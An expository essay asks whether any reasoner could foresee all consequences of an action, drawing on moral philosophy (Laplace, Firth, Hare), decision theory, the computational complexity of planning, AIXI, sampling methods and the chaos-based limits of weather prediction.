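# Bounded attention and the limits of foreseeing the consequences of an action

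## What would it take to foresee every consequence of an action?

Exhaustive foresight means predicting and weighing every possible outcome of every available action before choosing. No person does this, but many theories of rational choice start from something close to it, since they rank actions by their consequences. For two centuries, philosophers and scientists have imagined reasoners who could do it. A confident version of the idea holds that a sufficiently advanced reasoner could quickly predict and weigh all the predictable consequences of an action.

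Several disciplines bear on whether that is true. Decision theory supplies the rule for weighing uncertain outcomes, computer science studies how long a calculation must take, and physics sets bounds on how far ahead a forecast can stay accurate. Research on bounded rationality examines how agents with limited time, information and computing power can choose well. It developed largely as a reaction against the picture of an agent who considers every consequence.

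The claim that a sufficiently advanced agent could foresee every consequence is true by definition, and uninformative, if "sufficiently advanced" means "advanced enough to foresee everything". *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend), offers a more usable sense. It defines "advanced" informally, by listing traits that would make an agent advanced. These include choosing actions by their expected consequences and being efficient relative to people, which roughly means making no mistakes that people could predict. The list does not include omniscience, and the entry allows for problems on which an advanced agent might do no better than a human, because the one good solution would take too much computation to find and every other attempt is equally poor.

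### Four imagined reasoners

In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace (1814) described an intelligence that knows all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it at a single instant, and is vast enough to analyse these data. It could cover the motion of the largest bodies and the lightest atom in one formula, and for it "nothing would be uncertain". Laplace thought that human science moves towards this ideal but will always remain "infinitely removed" from it. His best example of this progress was the prediction of a comet's return. Halley recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as one body and predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Clairaut then made "immense calculations" of how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and predicted that it would pass closest to the sun near the start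 of April 1759. It did so within a month of that date.

Laplace's intelligence can predict the future, but it isn't yet equipped to choose an action. It foresees only one future, because Laplace held that every event, including an act of will, follows necessarily from what came before. Someone deciding what to do has to compare several futures, most of which will never happen. Laplace also gave his intelligence no preferences by which to compare them.

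In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth used an all-knowing figure for a different purpose, to explain what moral statements mean. On his analysis, quoted in Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, to apply an ethical predicate to something is to say that any "ideal observer" would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) lists the observer's six traits. It is omniscient about non-ethical facts; "omnipercipient", meaning that it can visualise, imagine and use all this information simultaneously; disinterested; dispassionate; consistent; and otherwise like a normal person. Omnipercipience is a separate requirement from omniscience because a mind could store every fact and still use only a few at once. Firth remarked that any plausible description of the observer would be "a partial description of God".

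Firth's observer is a definition, or the main part of one. Critics object that nobody could know how such a being would react. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, for instance, pointed to our ignorance of the subtle and long-term effects of people's characters on everyone they might touch. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, replies that the theory explains what rightness is and does not commit anyone to a decision procedure. We need only predict the observer's reactions reliably, as we can predict a bat's behaviour without having echolocation, and Kawall thinks people can get the information they need in a broad range of cases. He sees no reason to think the verdict on a white lie would depend on the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri. Ben-Moshe is sceptical of some of these answers and argues that Firth over-idealised the observer, so much that it is unclear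 why its verdicts should bind or motivate us.

Kawall seems right that a definition can be correct even if nothing satisfies it. But if the theory can be true without an ideal observer ever existing, then it gives no support to the idea that one could exist.

R. M. Hare's "archangel" comes closer to the claim, because speed is part of the description. Hare, an Oxford moral philosopher, presented the figure in *Moral Thinking* (1981). In the passage that the online guide *Philosophers* reproduces, the archangel meets a new situation and is able "at once to scan all its properties, including the consequences of alternative actions". The archangel then frames a universal principle that he could accept whichever role in the situation he had to play. His opposite is the "prole", who has every human weakness and cannot think critically at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard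 Mervyn Hare* explains that these are roles each of us learns to alternate between, not two kinds of people. The archangel is therefore an ideal of moral thinking, which people imitate with varying success when they have time.

Giubilini and Savulescu propose an artificial moral advisor, software that would gather information from its surroundings, process it using moral criteria supplied by the user, and report which option best meets those criteria. It would do what people lack the time and mental resources to do, including "going through all the possible options and assessing all the expected utilities", and would do it faster than a brain could.

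Firth had to give his observer all the non-ethical facts, because a rule for picking out the morally relevant ones would have built a view of morality into his definition of it. A working program in the observer's role has to select facts. Giubilini and Savulescu let the user's values determine which ones, so a utilitarian's advisor and a Catholic's might collect different facts about the same case. This is sensible design, but it narrows the promise considerably, because the program would go through all the options and utilities only within what it had already picked out as relevant. One precedent they cite is even more modest. It is an American phone app that finds restaurants serving vegan, vegetarian or humanely raised food, which requires matching a list against a criterion but not forecasting what a meal will lead to.

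### A cup and two bins

The same paper opens with someone who wants to recycle an empty cup but does not know what it is made of or whether what goes into a given bin reaches an efficient recycler. The case is simple enough to illustrate the basic terms used to describe a choice. The numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose she has three options: put the cup in the recycling bin in front of her, put it in the general waste bin beside it, or carry it to her office, which may have a special bin for plastic-lined cups. A *consequence* of an option is anything that happens because she took it and would not have happened otherwise. A *side effect* is a consequence that she does not aim at, such as coffee dripping into her bag on the way. Exhaustive foresight has to include side effects, even though a person can foresee one without intending it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the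 example of a man who intends to get drunk and knows that he will have a hangover, but does not intend to have one.

The *utility* of an outcome is a number representing how good it is, and the *expected utility* of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a recycled cup has a utility of 10, a cup in general waste 0, and a cup whose lining spoils a whole load of recycling −20. If a cup put in the recycling bin has a 0.6 probability of being recycled and a 0.4 probability of spoiling a load, the expected utility of recycling it is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2, so general waste, at 0, is the better option.

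Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* notes that an agent with uncertain forecasts needs a utility function, not just a ranking of outcomes. In the cup example, if the spoiled load is valued at −10 instead of −20, the three outcomes keep the same order, but the recycling bin's expected utility rises to +2, making it a better choice than general waste.

Carrying the cup to the office scores −1 for the bother and drips, and there is an even chance that she finds a bin for lined cups when she arrives. If she looks only one step ahead, she counts only the −1 and drops the cup in general waste. If she looks two steps ahead, carrying it is worth −1 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 4, the best of the three options. Her *horizon* is the number of steps, or the length of time, over which she considers consequences. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each situation that may arise. The policy worth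 4 is to carry the cup, use the special bin if there is one, and otherwise use general waste. The *consequence tree* is the whole branching structure of things she might do and things that might then happen.

Exhaustive foresight applies this calculation to the entire tree. Call everything that has been done and observed so far a history, *h*. Then the value of a history is

$$V(h) = \max_{a} \sum_{o} P(o \mid h, a)\,\bigl[\,r(h,a,o) + V(hao)\,\bigr]$$

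Here *a* ranges over the available actions and *o* over the possible outcomes of each. *P* is the probability of an outcome given the history and the action, *r* is the reward, or utility, received at that step, and *hao* is the old history with the new action and outcome added. Each action's value is the sum, over all its outcomes, of the immediate reward plus the value of the history that follows, weighted by the outcome's probability. The value of the present history is the largest of these sums, and the action that yields it is the one to take.

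*V* appears on both sides of the definition, so the reasoner has to work backward from the ends of the tree to the present. Without a horizon, the tree may have no last branch to start from. The simplest solution is to fix a horizon and set the value of everything beyond it to zero. With a horizon of two steps, the formula gives the 4 we just found for the cup.

### Two meanings of "predictable"

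The claim covers only the *predictable* consequences, so it depends heavily on what "predictable" means. It can mean that the evidence and the laws of nature fix the consequence, or at least its probability, whether or not anyone can derive it. Or it can mean that this particular reasoner can work the consequence out in the time it has. Chess shows how much these meanings differ. The rules and the position settle whether White can force a win, and both players have every relevant fact, but a player with two minutes left may have no hope of finding the answer.

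If "predictable" means "within this reasoner's reach", the claim means little more than that an advanced reasoner can work out whatever it can work out and take it into account, which is also true of a child at the bins. The claim is only nearly trivial, because a reasoner might work something out and then give it no weight. Whether the claim is true also depends on what "all" means. Someone with half a minute to spare might have time to examine the cup's lining, ask a cleaner where the bags go, or find a lid, but not to do all three. If "all the predictable consequences" means each one she could have worked out had she spent her time on it, the claim is false of her and of any reasoner with more open questions than it has time to answer. It is nearly trivial only if "all" means the consequences she can work out together in the time she has.

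The claim is very strong if "predictable" means "fixed by the evidence and the laws". The reasoner must work out everything that follows from what it knows before a deadline, however long the derivation. This standard is weaker than Laplace's in one respect. His intelligence had complete data, whereas a reasoner with incomplete data would only have to give probabilities, which Laplace described as relative partly to our ignorance and partly to our knowledge. But it would have to give the right probability for every branch of the tree. An argument for the claim in its easy sense does not establish it in this one.

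### What the strong claim requires

A real reasoner would have to obtain several things that are given in the formula. These are largely independent, so a surplus of one does not make up for a shortage of another.

The probabilities *P* can be estimated only if the future can be inferred from the evidence. Whether the recycling gets spoiled may depend on what strangers throw into the bin this afternoon, and thinking longer about the cup won't reveal that. In chaotic systems, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so even very good measurements support a forecast for only a limited time.

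The reasoner must also have thought of the relevant possibilities. The formula takes a maximum over a list of actions and a sum over a list of outcomes, and anything missing from those lists is left out of the calculation entirely, rather than given a low probability. If the woman with the cup has never heard of bins for lined cups, she will not consider the option worth 4, and will choose one worth 0 even if her arithmetic is correct. A faster computer working from the same lists would only reach the same answer sooner. Firth's omniscience and the archangel's superhuman knowledge remove this problem by assumption, but people writing software cannot assume it away.

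The results then have to be sorted and valued, which is the job of *r*. Giubilini and Savulescu take the values from the user. Hare's archangel is supposed to weigh all the relevant preferences of everyone concerned equally, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that this leaves open which preferences count and how to compare their strength. For example, it is unclear whether a wish about one's neighbours' private habits should count if those habits never affect one's own life. Hare was inclined to give weight to all preferences but left the matter as "unfinished business". Strength is also hard to compare. One man feels like doing something but, for no compelling reason, doesn't do it; another does it with no prior feeling of wanting to. The encyclopedia calls the question of who had the stronger preference "liable to be unanswerable". If so, a reasoner could know every fact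 about the two men and still have no numbers for comparing their preferences.

Finally, the computation has to finish while there is still time to act. Hare's archangel can scan the consequences "at once" only because Hare stipulates it. Even with Newton's laws and the records of earlier returns, Clairaut needed immense calculations to follow one comet past two planets. Each further step multiplies the branches, and the cup example has just five endings because it stops after two steps and leaves out almost everything that could happen on the way to the office.

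## How much computation would exhaustive foresight need?

Suppose a reasoner has ten possible actions at every step, and each action has five possible outcomes. Every step then multiplies the number of branches by 50, so a consequence tree ten steps deep has $50^{10}$ endings, or about $10^{17}$. A computer that evaluates a billion endings a second would need about three years to evaluate them all, and about 155 years to look one step further. A machine a million times faster could look only three or four steps further in the same time, because $50^3$ is 125,000 and $50^4$ is 6.25 million.

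Chess gives a much larger number. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) estimates that a player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position. One move by each side therefore gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives $10^{120}$ variations. The paper says that a machine examining one variation per microsecond would need over $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move, though the division actually gives more than $10^{106}$ years. *Shannon's 1950 chess paper* (Hsu, 2025) puts current hardware at about $10^8$ times the speed Shannon assumed. At a thousand possibilities per pair of moves, that is enough to look ahead fewer than three extra moves by each side.

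However, many different games pass through the same position. Shannon put the number of possible positions at roughly $10^{43}$, and a reasoner who worked out the right move once for each position could ignore the $10^{120}$ variations. This would cut the work by a factor of about $10^{77}$ on the same hardware, but there would still be far too much to do.

Sometimes a shortcut lets a player do as well without any search as by examining the whole game tree. In Nim, players take turns removing matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. Shannon describes a way to tell who is winning by writing the pile sizes in binary, one above another, and counting the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against correct play. Piles of 1, 2 and 3 matches are 01, 10 and 11, which puts two ones in each column, so the player about to move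 is in a losing position.

The size of a tree therefore measures how much computation it takes to check every branch. To show that exhaustive foresight is infeasible, we'd also need to know that every other method of getting the same answer is slow.

### How to measure the difficulty of a problem

Computational complexity theory tries to establish this kind of result. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, introduces it with a salad bar. If the taste of a salad were the sum of the tastes of its ingredients, a customer could judge each ingredient once and take the ones he likes. But he may love sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple separately and find them disgusting together, so he has to judge combinations. Thirty ingredients make $2^{30} - 1$ salads, just over a billion, which would take 34 years at one a second. At a billion a second, 50 ingredients take 13 days and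 60 take about 37 years. (Stenseke has 37 billion years for the last figure, apparently a slip.)

Complexity theorists count operations instead of seconds, because a faster computer takes less time but still has to perform every operation. They measure how the count grows with *n*, the size of the problem. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class P if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of operations grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Theorists call such problems tractable. A problem belongs to NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes much longer. For example, it may be hard to find numbers in a list that add up to exactly 1,000, but it is easy to check a proposed selection by adding it up. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however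 long it takes.

Every problem in P is in NP, and every problem in NP is in PSPACE. Nearly all computer scientists believe that NP contains problems outside P, but nobody has proved this, or even that PSPACE is larger than P. A problem is "hard" for one of these classes if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in the class, and "complete" if it also belongs to the class.

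An undecidable problem is one that no method can solve in every case, even with unlimited time and memory. Alan Turing gave the standard example in 1936, when he proved that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop.

### From one act to a whole plan

Stenseke applies these ideas to an agent trying to bring about the best outcome. He first gives the agent an oracle, an imaginary device that reports the value of any act's outcome in a single operation. Because the oracle does all the prediction, the agent only has to compare the values.

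With *n* possible acts, the agent asks about each in turn and remembers the best so far, so the work grows in proportion to *n*. If each outcome has several kinds of value, such as pleasure, fairness and trust, and these simply add up, the agent asks once for each act and each kind of value, which is still tractable. Choosing the best plan of up to two different acts is also tractable. Four acts give ten such plans, or 16 if order matters, and in both cases the number of plans grows roughly as the square of *n*.

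Exhaustive foresight becomes difficult when a plan may contain any number of the *n* acts. Four acts give 15 plans if order does not matter and 64 if it does. Ten acts give 1,023 unordered plans and 9,864,100 ordered ones. Twenty acts give about a million unordered plans and $6.6 \times 10^{18}$ ordered ones. An agent making a billion calls a second would need over 200 years to get through the ordered plans. The number of unordered plans grows exponentially, and the number of ordered plans grows factorially, which is faster.

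This result doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. If a plan's value can be anything, regardless of what its parts are worth, an agent that skips one plan can't rule out that the skipped plan was the best. That is a strong assumption, because many acts don't interact. Whether someone recycles a cup usually has no bearing on whether she should phone her sister, and if she knows this, she can decide the two separately. Ten acts that don't interact need ten evaluations instead of 1,023. The exponential growth comes from interactions between acts, so the amount of computation planning needs depends on how many acts interact and how.

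### Without the oracle

A real agent has to predict the outcomes itself. One common tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable has a table of probabilities given its direct causes. In Stenseke's example, the agent wants to know the probability of a collision in a trolley problem with eight variables, including whether it is a public holiday, whether the train operators are stressed and whether someone pulls a lever. He cites Cooper's 1990 proof that exact inference in such networks is NP-hard, and Dagum and Luby's 1993 proof that approximate inference is also NP-hard.

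Both proofs concern arbitrary networks. If the variables form a chain, with each affecting only the next, the agent can work through them in order, and the number of operations grows only as $nv^2$, where *n* is the number of variables and *v* is the number of values each can take. Inference becomes hard when many variables depend on many others.

Planning can be hard even when nothing is uncertain. In STRIPS, a planning language from 1971, a state of the world is a list of facts, each true or false. An action is available when certain facts hold, and it makes some facts true and others false. The planner is given the starting state and the single result of every action, and must decide whether some sequence of actions reaches a goal. Bylander proved in 1994 that this problem is PSPACE-complete. One reason it is hard is that *n* facts can describe $2^n$ states, and even the shortest plan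 may have to pass through a large share of them. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 64 discs can be described in half a page, but its shortest solution has $2^{64} - 1$ moves.

The problem stays within PSPACE because a planner can divide it. To look for a plan of a million steps, the planner tries each possible halfway state in turn and checks whether half a million steps can lead there and another half million can lead on to the goal. It splits each check the same way and reuses the same memory, so it never has to store the whole search, but the search takes an enormous amount of time.

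*On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms* (2011) proves that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete across a whole family of planning languages, from a very simple form of STRIPS to much richer ones. Severely restricting the actions may not make the problem much easier. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS$_{1}^{1}$* (2026) reports that it is still PSPACE-complete when each action has one effect and at most two preconditions, contrary to what Bylander had conjectured. With one effect and one precondition, the problem is NP-hard, but its exact complexity is still unknown more than thirty years after Bylander's paper.

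Markov decision problems add chance and rewards. The probability of the next state depends only on the present state and the action, so the agent can ignore how it got there. The value *V* then belongs to a state instead of a history, and histories that lead to the same state no longer need separate calculations. One round of the calculation considers every state, action and possible next state, so *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) gives the computation per round as proportional to $|S|^2|A|$, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions. The computation is polynomial both for each round and for the methods as a whole.

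The computation is polynomial in the number of *listed* states, but that number grows exponentially with the number of variables. Thirty yes-or-no variables describe about a billion states, and 300 describe about $10^{90}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could list that many states, so the polynomial bound does not make the problem tractable for an agent whose situation involves 300 such variables.

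Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, showed that these problems are complete for P, and concluded that highly parallel methods most likely cannot solve them. Extra processors still help, because each round of the calculation treats every state separately, so the states can be divided among them. But even if the number of processors grew polynomially with the problem, the time needed would probably not stay almost level. When each action has only one possible result, a parallel computer can solve the problem very fast.

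So far we have assumed that the agent can always see what state it is in. If it cannot, it has to assign a probability to each state it might be in, and a good plan has to allow for what it will learn along the way. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that this partially observed version of the problem is PSPACE-complete over a finite horizon. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that it is undecidable over an infinite horizon.

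This last result depends on how exact the answer has to be. If rewards are bounded and an agent discounts them by a fixed fraction at each step, it can ignore everything beyond some finite step at a small, known loss. A computer can solve the remaining problem, though perhaps extremely slowly. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* therefore seems to go too far in describing the problem as undecidable even for an agent that discounts later rewards and wants only an approximately optimal policy.

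### AIXI

In a Markov decision problem, someone gives the agent the probabilities. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that he presented at length in *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005), has to get them from experience. AIXI chooses actions by the formula for *V(h)* given earlier, up to a fixed horizon, and obtains the probability of each outcome by considering every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the world:

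$$P(o \mid h, a) = \frac{\sum_{q \to hao} 2^{-\ell(q)}}{\sum_{q \to h} 2^{-\ell(q)}}$$

Here $q \to h$ means that the program *q*, given the actions in the history *h*, prints the outcomes in *h*, and $\ell(q)$ is the length of the program in bits. The sum includes only programs that reproduce the past outcomes. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so simpler hypotheses count for more. The probability of an outcome is the share of the total weight of these programs that belongs to those predicting it.

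AIXI is a very pure form of exhaustive foresight. It considers every branch up to its horizon and every possibility that a program could describe, so it would not overlook a bin just because nobody had told it that such bins exist. But no computer can do this calculation. Some programs run forever without printing the next outcome, and Turing's proof implies that no general method can identify them all. A computer could run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding up the weights of those that have printed something, but it could never determine how much weight was still to come, or how far its probabilities were from the correct ones.

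Hutter also described a version that a computer could run, called AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs of up to *l* bits that take at most *t* steps. Each decision then takes time proportional to $t \cdot 2^l$. If *l* is 100, about the length of a dozen characters of text, each decision involves about $10^{30}$ programs.

### Does hardness mean impossibility?

Stenseke concludes from results like these, and others about logic, learning and strategic interaction, that "perfect moral machines are impossible". He recommends that developers aim for the best that limited resources allow.

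If a perfect machine must find the best act in every conceivable situation, however large, then Stenseke is right that no machine can be perfect, and the undecidable cases are enough to show this. But a machine might fall short of this standard and still find the best act in every situation it meets. An NP-hardness result means that, if P and NP differ, no method is fast on all instances of a problem. The instances that come up in practice may be small, or may have a structure that makes them easy. Stenseke acknowledges this, noting that many NP-hard problems have methods whose running time grows steeply with only one feature of the input, so they remain fast as long as that feature stays small. He also warns against reading too much into membership of P, since a method that takes $n^{100}$ operations is polynomial but too slow to use.

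The history of planning software supports the objection. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) points out that many planning systems work well across a wide range of domains despite Bylander's theorem. Bylander attributed this to their designers' use of analysis and algorithms suited to each domain. That approach helps a reasoner that knows which kind of domain it is in. It helps less when the reasoner must trace the consequences of any action, because a single decision can affect many domains at once.

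The reliance on unproved conjectures seems to me a weaker ground for doubt.

If P equaled NP, many of the hardness results would no longer rule out efficient methods, but few experts expect that, and several results would survive. Mundhenk, Goldsmith, Lusena and colleagues (2000) observe in *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* that when the description of a system is compact enough, provably no method can compute the best policy in polynomial time. The undecidability results and the count of calls to Stenseke's oracle also don't depend on any unproven conjecture.

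A more promising response is to settle for an approximately best act. This sometimes makes a hard problem easy, but often it doesn't. Stenseke gives the example of a kindergarten with more children than babysitters. A babysitter watching one child learns what that child is doing, while the others keep changing unobserved. This is a "restless bandit" problem, in which the options change even when the agent leaves them alone. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1994 that it is PSPACE-hard even to tell whether the best policy would earn any reward. A method that always got at least half of the best possible reward could be used to answer that question, so finding such a policy is just as hard.

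*Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* gives similar results for several kinds of partially observed problem. For some, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a policy within a constant factor, or a constant amount, of the best. For others, such a method exists only if complexity classes that most theorists think are different, such as P and NP, are the same.

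Iris van Rooij and colleagues, cognitive scientists who study which computations are feasible for a mind, argue that approximation does not by itself make an intractable problem tractable. On their view, anyone who claims that an agent reasons quickly has to say which restrictions on its problems make that possible. Stenseke mentions one such restriction from later work by Dagum and Luby, whose method approximates inference in polynomial time as long as no conditional probability is too close to zero. But the world may not meet such restrictions. An agent that treats many interacting causes as a simple chain will get an answer quickly, but the answer may be wrong.

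An agent can also consider only policies with short descriptions. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that finding the best such policy, in a partially observed problem with a finite horizon, belongs to a class that lies within PSPACE and is probably smaller. This is an improvement, but the problem is still NP-hard, and the best of these policies may be much worse than the best policy overall.

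### Sampling the tree

Sampling is probably the most impressive way to avoid searching the whole tree. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, assume that the agent has a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a next state, drawn at random with the right probabilities. The agent simulates each of its *k* actions *C* times from the present state, then does the same from every state it has reached, to a depth of *H* steps. It gives the states at the bottom a value of zero and works back up, averaging over the samples for each action and taking the best action at each state.

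The work grows as $(kC)^H$, which does not depend on the number of states in the world. An opinion poll needs no more respondents in a large country than in a small one for much the same reason. The agent needs only the average value of the possible next states, not the probability of each, and a moderate sample gives a good estimate of an average. Kearns and colleagues proved that a tree covering a vanishing fraction of the full one is enough to choose a nearly optimal action.

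However, *H* is still in the exponent, so the guarantee takes a great deal of computation. Suppose there are two actions, no reward exceeds 1 in size, and each step's reward counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, so no policy can be worth more than 10. To guarantee a value within 1 of the best possible, an agent following the theorem's formulas would search to a depth of 79 and take about 55 billion samples per action at every state, which makes a tree of around $10^{872}$ nodes. In practice, far fewer samples may be enough. Kearns and colleagues also suggest sampling less at greater depths, which reduces the running time to roughly its square root, but this only halves the exponent.

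They also proved that no method can do fundamentally better if it relies only on a simulator and must work in every possible world. Their proof uses a world that works like a combination lock. The agent chooses between two actions at each of *H* steps, and every sequence of choices leads to a different final state, only one of which carries a reward. The earlier steps give no information about where the reward is, so the agent needs on the order of $2^H$ calls to the simulator to find it. Sampling doesn't help because each action has only one outcome, which leaves nothing to average.

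The guarantee also requires an accurate simulator. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) describes sparse sampling as assuming that the probabilities of the next states are known. If those probabilities are wrong, more samples only give a more precise estimate of the wrong value.

*Graph Sparse Sampling* (Lev-Yehudi and Indelman, 2026) avoids the exponential growth in computation that comes with looking further ahead by replacing the tree with a series of layers. At each step, the planner draws a single pool of possible next states and uses it to evaluate all the actions under consideration, giving each state more weight when judging actions that are more likely to lead to it. With a thousand states in each layer and ten actions per state, each step takes about ten million evaluations, so ten steps take about a hundred million. Another step adds about ten million more, whereas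 in a tree it would multiply the total.

Lev-Yehudi and Indelman prove that, under certain conditions, the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows only polynomially with the horizon. The futures of different actions must overlap enough for a shared pool of samples to be informative about all of them, values must not jump abruptly between neighbouring states or actions, and the actions sampled must include some close to the best. These conditions are plausible for steering a vehicle, where slightly different turns of the wheel lead to much the same places. The combination lock completely violates the first condition, since no two sequences of choices lead to the same state, and the agent learns almost nothing about the other sequences from trying one.

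## How far can the future be predicted, however much one computes?

The planning methods described so far take as given the probabilities of outcomes or a simulator that supplies them. A simulator of the real world starts from measurements of the present, and no measurement is exact. These errors often do little harm, as in Clairaut's forecast for Halley's comet. In a chaotic system, however, even a tiny starting error eventually makes the forecast no better than a guess.

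### How errors grow

Suppose a forecast starts with an error $\delta$, which grows in proportion to $e^{\lambda t}$, where *t* is time and $\lambda$ is the growth rate, known as the Lyapunov exponent. If the person using the forecast can tolerate an error of up to $\Delta$, it stays useful for a time

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

If the error doubles every two days, $\lambda$ is about 0.35 per day. Halving the starting error makes the forecast last two days longer. Cutting it a thousandfold, which takes about ten halvings, adds about twenty days, and a further thousandfold cut adds only twenty more. To forecast a position to within a metre a year ahead, someone would have to start with an error of about $10^{-55}$ metres. That is about $10^{20}$ times smaller than the Planck length, the scale at which physicists expect the ordinary notion of distance to break down.

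The formula does not include computing power. A faster computer can remove errors from rough calculation, but not errors in the measurements. The tolerated error matters as much as the starting error. Accepting an error eight times as large extends the forecast by six days. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) likewise defines predictability time relative to the uncertainty tolerated in a forecast.

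The formula describes how the error grows on average while it is still small. In weather forecasting, the error stops growing once the forecast differs from reality about as much as two randomly chosen days at the same time of year differ from each other.

### Lorenz's finite limit

This kind of chaos sets no final horizon, because a small enough starting error makes *T* as long as anyone likes. Edward Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, argued that some systems are harder to predict. The atmosphere contains eddies, or swirls, of every size from a gust round a building to a storm system thousands of kilometres across. Small eddies change faster than large ones, so errors in them grow faster and then spread to larger eddies.

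*Predictability*, a review of the subject, takes the time an error needs to spread from eddies of one size to eddies twice as large to be roughly the time the larger eddy takes to turn over. In three-dimensional turbulence, halving the size of an eddy multiplies its turnover time by $2^{-2/3}$, or about 0.63. The times for all the steps therefore form a geometric series with a finite sum, as *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* explains. Suppose the last step, to the largest eddies, takes four days (an invented figure). An error that starts in infinitely small eddies then reaches the largest in

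$$4\,(1 + 0.63 + 0.63^2 + \dots) = \frac{4}{1 - 0.63} \approx 10.8 \text{ days}$$

An error that starts in eddies an eighth the size of the largest takes 8.1 days to spread to the largest. If better instruments confine the error to eddies a thousandth of that size, it takes 10.7 days, and no further improvement can add more than a few hours. Only a starting error of exactly zero would escape the limit. Lorenz concluded that such systems, although deterministic, are "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems".

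The argument depends on small eddies turning over faster than large ones. If the energy of the motion falls off steeply enough towards small scales, they don't, so the steps all take about equally long and their sum has no limit. Lorenz also used equations for two-dimensional flow while emphasising an energy distribution typical of three-dimensional turbulence. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* describes this mismatch as the main objection to his model. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) reports that in two-dimensional equations, interactions among many eddies can even make the large-scale motion more predictable.

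Theory alone doesn't settle how far ahead the weather can be predicted. It guarantees that predictability decays, but Lorenz (1975) wrote that it "says nothing about the rate of decay". The familiar figure of two weeks comes from a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated from an early model of the atmosphere in which errors doubled every five days.

### The two-week limit since 2023

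Nobody can rerun the atmosphere, so researchers run a model of it several times from almost identical starting states and measure how quickly the runs diverge. Lorenz (1982) noted that most estimates of how far ahead the weather can be predicted came from this method. The result describes the model, and it applies to the atmosphere only if errors grow in the model as they do in the atmosphere.

This has become important because neural networks trained on past weather now forecast as well as models that solve the equations of physics. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, compared the neural network Pangu-Weather with the physics-based model ICON. They ran each model five times from slightly different versions of the weather on 26 June 2021. When the initial differences were as large as present uncertainty about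 the starting state, the runs diverged at similar rates in both models. When the initial differences were a thousand times smaller, ICON's runs diverged extremely fast at first and then slowed, as Lorenz's argument implies, while Pangu-Weather's diverged slowly from the start. After three days, the energy of the wind differences between Pangu-Weather's runs was about 100,000 times smaller than between ICON's.

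*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, a larger study published by Selz and Craig in 2026, tested six machine-learned models with ten sizes of starting difference. It counted a forecast as useless once the energy of the differences reached a quarter of its eventual maximum. By this standard, forecasts from ICON, a physics-based model, stayed useful for at most 12 to 13 days, however small the starting differences were. Some of the machine-learned models showed no limit. For others, the useful period levelled off at about 15 to 17 days, but mainly because of numerical noise, which in some cases disappeared when the same model ran on a different kind of processor. Selz and Craig conclude that physics-based models are more reliable on this question.

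Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, reached a different view by asking whether *any* starting state would have produced a good long forecast. They took GraphCast, another machine-learned model, and repeatedly adjusted its starting state to bring the forecast closer to what the weather had in fact done. They did this for 732 starting times in 2020 and cut the average error at ten days by 86 per cent. For 61 of those times they tuned the forecast over 32 days, and it stayed useful by a common standard for 27.5 days. (The standard is a correlation of at least 0.6 between the predicted and actual departures from normal conditions.)

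Nobody could have issued these forecasts in advance, because the tuning uses the weather that followed. Vonich and Hakim present them as proof that suitable starting states exist, and argue that the atmosphere must be at least this predictable on large scales. But the tuning may also change the starting state in ways that compensate for GraphCast's own errors. When they gave the same states to Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21 per cent, at four days, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast.

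Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, examined this problem with 36 starting dates from 2017. Adjusting the starting state reduced GraphCast's error over ten days by 79 per cent. Adjusting a small set of numbers inside GraphCast instead reduced it by 76 per cent. Making a separate adjustment for each day of the forecast reduced it by 87 per cent, though a method that flexible may be fitting one particular stretch of weather. Vonich and Hakim now say they are uncertain whether their 30-day result shows a longer limit in the atmosphere itself.

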